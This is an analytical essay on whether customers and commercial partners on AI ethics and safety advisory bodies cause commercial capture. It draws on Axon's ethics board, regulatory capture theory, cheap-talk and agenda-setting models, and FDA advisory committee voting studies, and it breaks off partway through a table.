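# Customers and partners on AI safety advisory bodies: commercial capture and the membership rules meant to prevent it

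## What these bodies are and what counts as capture

In April 2018 Axon, an American company that sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces, announced an ethics board to advise it on artificial intelligence. Two of the board's eight members ran law enforcement agencies at the time. Vera Bumpers was chief of the Houston Metro police, and Walter McNeil was sheriff of Leon County, Florida. Axon (2018) reported more than 18,000 law enforcement customers. It did not say whether the two members' agencies were among them, but both members ran the kind of agency it sells to.

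Companies whose products carry risks often ask outsiders for advice on ethics or safety, have a committee review their decisions, or join an industry body that writes rules for its members. A product's customers are the people and organisations that pay for it, and those organisations' employees. The company's partners resell the product, host it, invest in it or build on it. Customers and partners are often the outsiders who know most about the product in use, which is a good reason to offer them seats. But customers want the product and partners earn money when it sells, while much of the damage it can do is third-party harm, which falls on people who neither buy nor sell it, such as a pedestrian filmed by a police camera. Whether customers and partners push a body to favour sales or make it a better check on the company depends partly on the type of body.

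### Four kinds of body

The customer advisory board is the most openly commercial of these bodies. Fortune (2015) listed Dell, HP, IBM, Symantec and Wells Fargo among the companies that had one, and described the common purpose as getting advice from managers across an industry, especially from the company's top customers. One member, a logistics executive at the oilfield company Baker Hughes, compared the experience to a focus group. The handbook *Customer Advisory Boards* sorts the boards by whether they help plan future investments, create new products or improve existing ones, and lists better sales contact among the benefits. Forrester's *Fifteen Common B2B Customer Advisory Board Mistakes* recommends settling ground rules early, such as one member per sales account, which suggests that the boards have a commercial purpose.

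A customer advisory board has no formal power over the company, though its members' purchases give their opinions weight. Even sceptics of these boards think of them as market research. *Beware the consumer advisory board*, from the venture capital firm GV, advises companies to keep recruiting new volunteers from every important customer segment instead. Both methods leave out people who will never buy the product.

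A company ethics council officially has a public purpose. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Its examples include Microsoft's AETHER Committee, a group of 20 that advises the company's leadership, and an eight-member external council that Google closed a week after announcing it. Most such councils are advisory and cannot bind the company. In its first report, the Axon AI Ethics Board described its purpose as guiding and advising, not formally approving particular products. The only exception that Schuett and colleagues found in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which can override the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Even a binding ruling has only the force of a contract, so a company that defies one risks at most a claim for breach.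 Councils without such a contract can put pressure on the company through publicity and the threat of resignation.

A safety committee of the board of directors has a firmer legal basis. Directors set the company's priorities, oversee its risks and can replace its senior executives, and the committee has whatever part of that authority the full board delegates to it. Its weakness is that many directors work part-time and rely on management for information. Few AI developers had documented such a committee by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, scored OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver at 90% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and no other developer it reviewed above 25%.

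An industry self-regulatory body is an organisation through which an industry sets or enforces rules for its own members. Its authority extends across competing companies and usually comes from the terms of membership, which let it write a code, hear complaints and suspend or expel a firm that breaks the code. In some industries, a public regulator backs this authority. Customers can hold seats on these bodies in their own right, as they do in advertising, health care and the clearing of financial trades.

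### How a buyer's interest enters

The most obvious way a member can be captured is through their job. A serving police chief on the ethics board of a police supplier, for example, has an employer with a budget, a workload and equipment to choose. Barker, Hofer and Dobrzykowski (2024), in *Supply chain representation on the board of directors and firm performance*, describe the worry that directors who come from a customer or supplier may act for their main employer and neglect the shareholders of the company whose board they sit on. On a safety body, the same conflict could harm the public.

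People who have retired from a customer organization no longer draw its salary, but they may keep its outlook. In 2019 Axon added Kathleen O'Toole, a former Seattle police chief and Boston police commissioner, to its board. A former chief has no department to equip and can probably speak more freely than a serving one. But a former chief has also spent a career seeing policing from the buyer's side, and a rule about current employers does not address that.

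Partners have a different interest from customers, since they may not use the product themselves. A cloud company that hosts an AI model earns more when other people use the model more, so its revenue rises with the developer's sales. Schuett and colleagues suggest that ethics boards should advise on strategic partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. They think some of these deals could increase risk, though they don't consider such deals bad in themselves.

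Some investors are also customers. Fee and colleagues, cited in Minnick and Raman (2014), found that buyers are more likely to sit on a supplier's board when they own shares in the supplier. Such a member gains from a successful launch and loses from a scandal, both as a customer and as an owner.

The closeness of a board member's tie to the customer firm seems to matter, at least for profit. In *The Advantages of Including Customers on Your Board*, Bommaraju, Ahearne and colleagues (2019) studied 329 American firms that sell to other businesses and found that having a customer on the board was associated with an 11.7% gain in firm performance. The gain was 12.2% when the board member was an executive of the customer firm and 4.4% when the board member was only an independent director there.

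### What a charge of capture has to show

Writers use the word "capture" loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defined regulatory capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. If the same definition applied to an ethics board, a sheriff who persuaded the other members of anything would have captured it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more. They reserve the word for regulation that turns "consistently or repeatedly" from the public interest towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should, in their view, supply three things:

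- an account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest;
- action and intent by the interested party, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss had government agencies in mind. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes a legislature has passed to identify the public interest. A private body has no statute, but it usually has a charter or founding announcement whose stated purpose can serve as the standard instead. Axon gave its board the mission of providing expert guidance with particular attention to AI's impact on communities, which is specific enough to judge the board's later work by. Customers cannot capture a customer advisory board, because it has no public purpose and they are doing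 what the company invited them to do. However, the company writes the stated purpose, so it can make the test easier by choosing a narrow one.

Commercial capture is a lasting shift of a body's work away from its stated public purpose and towards the sales interests of the company or its buyers, with evidence that one of those parties caused it. The definition includes buyers because interests other than the regulated industry can capture a regulator, as Carpenter and Moss accept. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists health care, financial services, law and education among the groups that a government AI regulator would have to deal with because AI may threaten their economic interests. Organisations in all four fields also buy AI systems.

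This definition is looser than Carpenter and Moss's in that it does not require proof of intent. They require it even for cultural capture, James Kwak's term for when regulators absorb an industry's worldview and sincerely believe that advancing its agenda serves the public. That is probably too strict for a council of ten people who meet twice a year, where a police chief can steer a discussion towards what suits officers in good faith. The drawback of the looser test is that it makes capture easier to allege, and Carpenter and Moss think people already allege it far too often.

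Their reason is that influence and benefit have many innocent explanations. An industry may gain from a rule through coincidence, a regulator's mistake, or a sound policy that happens to suit it. They quote the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, describe a case that had been considered a classic example of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum, and later writers attributed this to established broadcasters who wanted to keep rivals out. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found no evidence that broadcasters had tried to exert improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

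The same chapter draws on Nolan McCarty's analysis of complex policy, where regulators depend on industry for specialised information. Regulators pursuing the public interest can still make decisions that favour industry, and the result may be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. An ethics board of professors and civil liberties lawyers is in much the same position when it needs a police chief to explain what happens on patrol. A chief whose explanation changes the board's mind has influenced it, but capture would require more, such as a series of decisions that favoured police buyers at the expense of the communities the board was supposed to consider.

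Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express algebraically. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is weak if B − K − C ≥ η still holds. It is strong if C > B − K − η, because the public would then do better with no regulation or a wholly new one. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture of government agencies is rare, but their algebra suggests that ethics councils are more vulnerable. A council that can only recommend has a small B, so a modest C is enough to make it worse than having no council. The false reassurance that its existence gives the public might be a large enough loss.

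A body can also fail because it is powerless, which is different from being captured. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the courts had limited the commission's functions, so it satisfied the public's demand for supervision even though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also predicted that the commission would lean towards the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one potentially interested observer expected.

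Olney's letter describes two problems, weakness and capture. A commission is weak if its supervision is only nominal, though it may still disagree with the railroads at every meeting. A captured commission takes the railroads' view and may have plenty of power. The remedies conflict because a powerless ethics council needs more authority, but giving a captured one more authority would increase the sales interest's influence.

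### Signs that outsiders can check

Capture of a safety body would mostly take the form that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive, in which firms weaken rules and enforcement. Older work focused more on firms that used rules to shut out competitors. Corrosion shows up largely as things that did not happen, so the place to start looking is agenda control, the power to decide which questions a body gets, when, and with what information. Axon, for example, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. When a topic is missing, the company is more likely to be responsible than a customer on the board, since the company usually decides what to bring. Showing that a customer was responsible would require minutes or a member's account of who kept the subject off the agenda. It also matters who can call a meeting. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board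 that can meet only at the company's request will not respond adequately to an emergency.

When a body records votes by name, they are the clearest evidence for assessing capture. If customers vote one way and everyone else the other, the cause could be capture, or the customers could have known more. A better test is to compare each member's votes on matters that affect their employer's interests with their votes on other matters.

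When a company rejects a recommendation, the rejection shows that its council is weak, but perhaps also that the council was independent enough to give unwelcome advice. A pattern of decisions is more informative than a single rejection. If the company accepts recommendations that cost it little and rejects every one that would delay a sale, commercial pressure is affecting the company's decisions and may not have influenced the council at all.

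Whoever appoints and removes members can change a body that becomes inconvenient. Axon's directors chose the first members of its ethics board, whereas Meta used a special formation committee for its Oversight Board. Schuett and colleagues prefer boards that choose their own later members, because a company that keeps that power can shift the board's direction over time. They also argue that no company should be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions.

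All these checks depend on what the body publishes. Axon promised one or two reports a year on its board's work. Meta's Oversight Board does not release its minutes, although it has sometimes let reporters into meetings. An outsider who can read both the recommendation and the company's response can at least see where they differ. If a body publishes nothing, outsiders cannot establish whether its members have been captured.

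### The evidence and its main gap

Charters and membership rules show what a body could do. Some members' views of what it actually did survive in resignation letters and recollections, usually from after a quarrel. Voting records and experiments can measure how paid ties affect judgement, but mostly in settings other than company safety bodies. Research on capture has long been limited. In 2014 Moss and Carpenter quoted Dal Bó's 2006 remark that empirical evidence on its causes and consequences was "scarce", and still thought it broadly correct. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues called AI ethics boards understudied.

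Hardly any studies examine customer members separately, partly because of how they classify directors. Bommaraju and colleagues estimate that one in three American business-to-business firms has a customer on its board of directors, and 92% of the customer directors in their sample counted as independent. A study that divides directors into insiders and independents therefore groups most customer directors with people who have no stake in the product.

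The studies that examine customers separately concern boards of directors, and they do not support the suspicion that customer members simply protect their deals with the company. *Stakeholders in the Boardroom* (Ambulkar, Ramaswami and colleagues, 2026) followed 306 business-to-business firms from 2007 to 2013. Firms with a customer on the board had better environmental performance, particularly in uncertain markets. Firms with a supplier on the board had worse environmental performance when costs and financial pressures were high. Because pollution falls largely on outsiders, this is the closest evidence on how customer members affect harm to third parties.

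In *Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 11,005 listed American firms between 2000 and 2022. Firms with a major corporate customer were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have recorded violations, and their penalties were 23.4% lower. The association was stronger where supplier and customer shared a director. Their explanation is that a supplier's scandal also hurts the customer, as Apple found after the suicides at its supplier Foxconn in 2010. The data cover only detected violations, and a shared director is not quite the same as a customer's delegate. The explanation also applies only when the harm reaches the customer. A police department might suffer badly for using a camera that misidentifies people, or hardly at all if nobody traces the mistake. Nobody appears to have directly compared ethics councils that face similar questions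 with and without customers present.

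## What theory predicts when buyers sit among the advisers

Whether a customer on a safety body presses for more safety or less depends mostly on who is harmed when something goes wrong. A buyer who would be harmed by a defect wants safeguards, as any other potential victim would. But when the buyer's use of the product harms other people, the buyer faces the added costs, delays or lost features that come with safeguards and gets little of the benefit.

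Economists call harm to third parties a negative externality. Hart (2009) gives the examples of a driver who runs down a pedestrian and a firm that pollutes, and thinks it makes sense for governments or courts to discourage such behaviour with prison sentences, fines or liability for the damage. Without a deterrent of this kind, the person who causes the harm has little financial reason to prevent it, and a seat on an advisory council doesn't provide one.

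### Who bears the harm

An investor who uses a broker is the clearest case of a buyer who wants protection, because the investor loses money if the broker cheats. An investor on a brokers' disciplinary body would want frequent investigations, and might want too many if the brokers were paying for them.

A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a mixed case. The patient suffers if the tool misses a tumour, but some of that harm comes back to the hospital through malpractice claims, repeat treatment and damage to its reputation. False alarms take up the radiologists' time and the hospital notices them at once, whereas a missed tumour may come to light years later in another hospital. A hospital executive on the toolmaker's safety board might therefore push harder to reduce false alarms than misses, unless the law made the hospital pay for both.

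When a police force buys body cameras, most of the harm falls on outsiders. Misidentification and long storage of footage mainly affect people who will never buy a camera, while the force benefits from wider searches and bigger archives. But the force could also be harmed if a battery catches fire on an officer's chest or a court throws out corrupted footage. A police chief could be an excellent adviser on batteries and a poor one on face recognition, so the test has to apply to each decision and not just to each member.

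### How much a biased adviser can tell a company

Suppose a company wants the right level of safeguards but depends on a customer for the facts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants something slightly different. Economists call this kind of advice "cheap talk" because the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and it does not bind the listener. Most ethics councils give this kind of advice.

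The true need for safeguards is t, a number between 0 (none) and 1 (the strictest possible). The adviser knows t, while the company knows only that every value is equally likely. The adviser sends a message, and the company then chooses a level of safeguards, y. The company's loss is (y − t)², so it wants y to match the need. The adviser's loss is (y − (t − b))², so the adviser wants safeguards looser than the need by b, the bias. Both sides know b. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture derives the results for an adviser who wants more than the listener does, and the results for a customer who wants less are the mirror image.

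Completely honest reporting fails immediately. If the company believed every report, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 who saw a need of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get exactly the safeguards they wanted. The company would anticipate this and stop taking the reports at face value.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the adviser says only whether the need is "low" or "high", with the boundary at c. The company's best response is the midpoint of whichever range it hears, c/2 or (1 + c)/2. For the adviser to use the two words truthfully, an adviser who sees a need of exactly c must be indifferent between them. That happens when the level the adviser wants, c − b, lies halfway between the company's two responses:

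c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ + 2b.

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.7. The company sets safeguards at 0.35 when it hears "low" and at 0.85 when it hears "high". An adviser who sees a need of 0.7 wants 0.6, which is halfway between those two levels. A boundary at 0.5 would not work. The company would then choose 0.25 or 0.75. An adviser who saw a need just above 0.5 would want about 0.4, which is closer to 0.25, and so would say "low" when the truth was "high".

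The same reasoning applies when there are more than two possible messages. Going up the scale, each range has to be shorter than the one below it by 4b. With N ranges, these differences add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1, the length of the scale. The largest N that meets this condition is the most messages the adviser can credibly use. With b = 0.1, the total is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the adviser can credibly use at most two.

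The table shows how quickly advice degrades. "Variance left" is the average squared gap between the safeguards the company chooses and the true need.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Boundaries between them | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

A company with no advice faces a variance of 0.083. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 cuts that to 0.031, but an adviser with a bias of 0.25 does not reduce it. These are best cases, because there is always another equilibrium in which the company ignores the adviser and the adviser has no reason to say anything meaningful. The result has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and published a corrected one.

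The ranges are also unequal, so the adviser is most informative when warning of danger. With b = 0.1, a reassurance places the need anywhere between 0 and 0.7, while a warning places it between 0.7 and 1. Reassurance serves the adviser's interest, so the company can believe it only if it covers a wide range of cases, including some fairly serious ones. A warning goes against that interest, so the company can believe it even when it covers a narrower range. A camera maker therefore learns much more when a police chief on its council says that a product is too dangerous to sell than when the chief says it is fine.

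A biased adviser cannot lower the average level of safeguards in this model. The company chooses a level of 0.35 seven times in ten and 0.85 three times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average need. Because the company has only coarse information, it sometimes chooses too high a level and sometimes too low. The adviser would also have preferred a more precise exchange, but the company couldn't believe more precise advice. Commercial capture doesn't occur as long as the company wants the right answer and knows how biased its adviser is.

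### When the company shares the bias

Because the company sells to the customer, it may also prefer safeguards looser than the need, and by a similar amount. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the standard result that when adviser and listener have common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser reveals everything. In that equilibrium, the company learns t exactly and sets safeguards at t − b. If b = 0.1, its safeguards are always 0.1 too low, even though the advice is truthful.

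An outsider who read that council's minutes would find frank, well-informed discussion. From that candour, the outsider could infer that the company and its customer agreed with each other, but not whether they were protecting anyone else.

By the measure in the table, good information helps a company a lot, even if the company misuses it slightly. A constant shortfall of 0.1 gives an average squared error of about 0.01, compared with 0.031 for the well-meaning company that gets only coarse advice. However, the measure treats excessive safeguards as just as bad as inadequate ones, and a pedestrian whom a camera misidentifies gains little from knowing that the company was too cautious elsewhere. Once the shared bias exceeds about 0.29, even a well-meaning company with no advice has a smaller average squared error.

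How well an adviser can inform a company depends on the gap between what each of them wants. Suppose the company wants safeguards 0.1 below the need, and its adviser is an independent expert who wants them to match the need exactly. To the company, the expert seems biased, always asking for 0.1 too much. The company therefore discounts the expert's warnings, and the boundary moves to 0.3, so that "high" covers the range from 0.3 to 1. A commercially minded company would thus learn more from its customers than from an independent expert, and could sincerely report that the customers gave better advice.

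### Adding a second adviser

Companies often respond to worries about a one-sided council by adding members. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the truth and speak publicly, one after the other. Consulting the second expert never helps if both lean the same way, but consulting both always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, a single round of advice cannot reveal everything, though a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

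Agreement between advisers is stronger evidence when their interests conflict. Suppose a police chief and a civil liberties lawyer both say that a feature needs few safeguards. The company can believe them, because the lawyer would have objected if the feature needed more. Agreement from a second police chief would add little evidence, because both chiefs have the same motive to understate the need.

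In an earlier version of their paper, from 1999, Krishna and Morgan work through an example with two experts biased in the same direction, by 1/40 and 1/9. In one equilibrium, the experts' combined advice sorts the possible needs into four ranges, and the widest covers about two-thirds of the scale. The less biased expert alone could also distinguish four ranges, but the widest would cover only 40%. The remaining variance would be about 0.025 with both experts in that equilibrium and about 0.008 with the less biased expert alone. Krishna and Morgan conclude that everyone, including the more biased expert, would agree in advance to consult only the less biased one.

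A company that already has one police chief on its council should therefore expect little from a second and more from someone who speaks for the people its cameras film. Those people are useful because they may want stricter safeguards than the company considers ideal. In the 1999 paper, the benefit disappears if both advisers are extremists or if an extremist speaks last. For example, a company might learn nothing from a council with one member who would approve anything and another who would ban everything.

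The theory also assumes that both advisers know the facts. A lawyer who has never seen the camera's error rates cannot contradict a police chief who has. The opposed adviser is useful only if the company gives that person the same information it gives the customer.

### Who decides what gets discussed

A balanced council can still fail if it never hears the important questions. In *Two faces of power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who measured power by who won recorded decisions. They argued that people also exercise power, less visibly, when they keep threatening topics out of public discussion. People can use a group's values and procedures to do this without having to win a vote.

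Management usually has most of the procedural power on a company council, but customers may have more influence over its values. If several members run police forces, the council could come to see "how should officers use this?" as a sensible question and "should anyone sell this?" as a naive one, even if nobody rules the second out of order. The voting record would then show little disagreement.

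Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model agenda control formally, with local school budget referendums in mind. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback level that the official does not control. Suppose the deciding voter would ideally spend 60 and dislikes overshooting and undershooting that figure equally. If the fallback is 50, the voter will accept anything up to 70. If the fallback is 20, the official can get 100. The worse the fallback, the more the official gains from controlling the proposal. The official's motive need not be cynical, and Romer and Rosenthal describe a school superintendent who may sincerely think the extra spending is important.

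The same logic applies to safeguards, with the direction reversed. Suppose a company wants as few safeguards as possible, the deciding council member thinks a level of 0.6 is right, and rejection keeps the product off the market, equivalent to a level of 1. The member will accept anything down to 0.2, which is as far from 0.6 as 1 is. If the deciding member is instead a customer who thinks 0.5 is right, the company can propose 0, no safeguards at all, and still win. A difference of 0.1 in the deciding member's preference therefore moves the outcome by 0.2. The membership rules determine how many customers must be on the council before one of them becomes the deciding member.

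The fallback can also be too loose. If the product is already on sale with safeguards of 0.3, the council would vote for something stricter if asked, so the company leaves the subject off the agenda and keeps 0.3. Keeping a subject off the agenda is Bachrach and Baratz's invisible power, and in this case it is the best move for whoever controls the proposals.

Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's advantage to barriers that stop anyone else from formulating alternatives. A council that can make its own proposals or amend the company's removes much of that advantage. A better fallback also helps. Romer and Rosenthal show that voters can be better off if the official may levy some tax without their approval, because this removes the threat of zero spending. A comparable rule for a safety council would let the company release a rejected product only with a standard set of protections. If those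 protections amounted to 0.7, the member who wants 0.6 would refuse anything below 0.5.

All of this assumes that a "no" vote binds the company. If the company may ignore its council, the outcome after a "no" vote is whatever the company would have done anyway, and the council's bargaining power comes from the embarrassment the company would face for ignoring it.

### Why industries police themselves lightly

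*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory body that, like a stock exchange, enforces rules against members cheating their customers. The body chooses how often to investigate its members and how to punish them, and the members then compete for customers by offering them contracts. Because the body aims to maximise its members' welfare, it investigates less often than customers would choose.

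Firms gain from lax enforcement even when they compete, because customers who cannot rely on investigators have to reward honesty themselves. Suppose a broker can steal $100 and the fine for theft is $300. If the body investigates one account in three, the expected fine is $100, which cancels the gain. If it investigates one in six, the expected fine is only $50, and the customer has to offer a bonus of about $50 for honest results. Competition would normally pass such a gain on to the customer, but a rival cannot win the business by offering to work without the bonus, because the customer would expect that rival to steal. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives otherwise competitive firms substantial market power.

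In the same model, the threat of government enforcement can reduce that power by making the industry body enforce more. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, and the results matched its predictions, including that oversight can largely offset the market power even when the government is less efficient at enforcement. The experiment's parameters were chosen to fit the theory, so the results show that people respond to these incentives as expected, but not how any actual industry behaves.

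In this model, customers are the victims and want more investigations than the firms do, which is a strong argument for seating them on bodies that police fraud against customers. The argument does not extend to third-party harm. If lax rules let a company sell a cheaper product that harms third parties, both the firms and their customers can gain, and giving customers half the seats would leave no member with a reason to object.

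### Customers can take their money away

In the models so far, advice is only talk, but a customer can also stop buying. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a decline in quality by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice). *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2016) quotes his definition of voice as an attempt "to change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs".

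Gans and colleagues treat complaints as part of an unwritten bargain, in which customers tell a firm that its quality has fallen and the firm offers a concession in return. They studied about 4 million tweets to or about US airlines and found that customers tweeted more when quality fell, especially about airlines that operated a large share of the flights in a market. Voice therefore seems to matter most where customers have few alternatives, though these passengers were again complaining about harm to themselves.

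An outside expert on a safety council has voice but very little exit, because a professor can resign and attract some press coverage without reducing the company's revenue. A customer who accounts for a tenth of sales can say the same things and be taken more seriously, and large buyers do sometimes withhold money, as advertisers have from social media companies. This is the best theoretical argument for having customers on these bodies. It fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that American suppliers with a major corporate customer had fewer recorded violations.

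Customers can also use the threat of leaving to weaken safeguards. A police force that dislikes a restriction on face recognition can hint that it will buy from a rival without one, and the company has just as much reason to give way. Because the threat strengthens whatever the customer wants, whether it protects outsiders still depends on the "who bears the harm" test. The threat is weaker when the customer has a long contract or years of data stored in the supplier's system.

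A safety body may make customers less likely to leave. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) compares two ways of disciplining an agent. Clients can punish poor performance through the agent's reputation, which also hurts honest agents who were unlucky, or they can rely on investigations, which cost more but penalise only proven fraud. An industry that sets up its own investigations can make its members better off and their clients worse off, because the investigations crowd out reputational penalties. By analogy, a buyer who would have dropped a risky product might keep it after hearing that an ethics council had looked at it.

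### What the models leave out

Real advisers can often show evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes the cheap-talk approach from an older one in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie. If a hospital holds error logs for a diagnostic tool, the company can ask for them and treat a refusal as a bad sign. A customer with a large bias could then be quite informative, contrary to what the table suggests. A council that can demand documents therefore needs to worry less about its members' motives than one that only listens to opinions.

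Customers also know different things. In Krishna and Morgan's model, both experts see the same facts, which is partly why a second expert biased in the same direction adds nothing. But a rural clinic and a city hospital may both want loose rules and still report different failures. A second customer can therefore be worth having for the new information, even if their opinion on how strict the rules should be adds nothing.

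The models also cover only one decision, on a single scale from loose to strict. Actual products raise many questions at once, and a member may trade a concession on one for a favour on another. Members who serve for years may protect a reputation for honest advice, but they may also learn which advice gets them reappointed.

An adviser can also be biased without being strategic. The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the true need and chooses words to get a preferred result. A retired police chief may instead underestimate the need and report that estimate honestly. If the chief always underestimated it by 0.1, the company could add 0.1 back and learn the truth, so sincere bias would do less damage than strategic bias of the same size. But the correction works only if the company knows the size of the error and wants to correct it.

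It is harder to know how far a salary, a supply contract or a career in policing shifts a person's judgement. Every number in the table depends on the size of that shift, b, which the models take as given and cannot be used to estimate. An adviser is still useful when b is 0.05 but no longer useful when it is 0.25.

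## What voting records and experiments show about paid ties

Measuring how far money shifts an adviser's judgement requires many decisions by named people who have declared their financial ties. The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, provide such a record. Their members are mostly academic doctors and scientists, who disclose their interests, discuss a drug in public and often vote on it. The FDA then makes its own decision.

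A committee member with a tie to a drug's sponsor, the company seeking its approval, usually receives money from the sponsor or owns its shares. That position is closer to a partner's than to a customer's, since a customer pays the company. The votes are therefore evidence of how people behave when they may gain from a product's success, and they apply to customers only by analogy.

### Members who advised the sponsor

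*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the sponsor voted in its favour more often than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The odds ratio was largest, at 4.97, for members who served only on the sponsor's advisory boards.

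Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reports that committee members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, so the odds were 52/48, or about 1.08. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.97 gives odds of about 5.4, which is a chance of 84%. That makes a favourable vote about 1.6 times as likely, not five times. The same article puts the chance of voting for the sponsor at 63% for members with any kind of tie to the sponsor alone.

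*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, Milbank Quarterly's press release on the study, reports that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it also tended to favour it if they had no such tie to a competitor. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members without ties.

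These findings don't prove that the ties caused the votes. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, and a doctor who has followed a drug for years may have good reasons to vote yes. The estimate for advisory boards rests on fairly few people. At a typical meeting, about 13% of participants had a declared conflict, and only about 14% of the declared interests involved an advisory board or steering committee.

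Even so, the result raises a concern about company ethics councils, because a seat on one is itself a tie to the company. A professor with no other tie may grow loyal to the people who invited them, or may have been invited for being sympathetic. But the effect may be weaker on an ethics council, because its job is to criticise the product, while a drug company's advisory board usually helps with it.

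Ties to several companies may remove the bias because the interests roughly cancel out, or because an expert with several clients depends less on any one of them. If the second explanation is right, a police force that buys from several camera makers might give franker advice than one that keeps its whole archive with a single supplier. Nobody seems to have tested that.

### Why removing conflicted members changed so little

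*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined whether FDA advisory committees would have reached different results without the members who had conflicts of interest. Peter Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. The study covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004, and at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of them.

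Excluding voters with a conflict would not have changed any of the 43 outcomes that could be tested. Only 76 meetings had a suitable vote on a particular drug, and voters with a conflict took part in 43 of those. The Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* overstated the size of this test when it reported that none of the 221 results would have changed.

The FDA then paid a contractor to extend the data to 2008 and add committees on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, found that excluding conflicted members would have changed 7 of 139 outcomes. Six of the changes would have made or broken a tie, half of them helping the product and half hurting it. The seventh would have reversed a committee's 9 to 6 vote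 backing FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, for young children.

These results are compatible with Pham-Kanter's. The committees in the contractor's data had about 12 members on average. If one member's tie raises the chance of a favourable vote from 52% to 63%, the sponsor gains about a ninth of a vote on average. Even a rise to 84% adds only about a third of a vote. Many votes are unanimous, as 34 of Lurie's 76 were. A real bias can therefore leave the committee's decisions unchanged. The same bias in each tied member would matter more on a council of eight with three customers.

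The bias can change a result when many members share it. In 2005 an FDA committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this case, but their data don't include it because it came too late and the FDA had also classed the meeting as a general one.

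The exclusion test also assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way. Lurie told the Los Angeles Times that a member without a conflict may be influenced by a neighbour who has one. If a police chief persuades three colleagues before the vote, removing only the chief's vote understates the chief's influence.

Both teams also compared how individual members voted at meetings where the vote was split. The table shows how many times as likely members with a paid tie were to vote for the product as members without one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

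| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39), 11 meetings | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10), 39 meetings |
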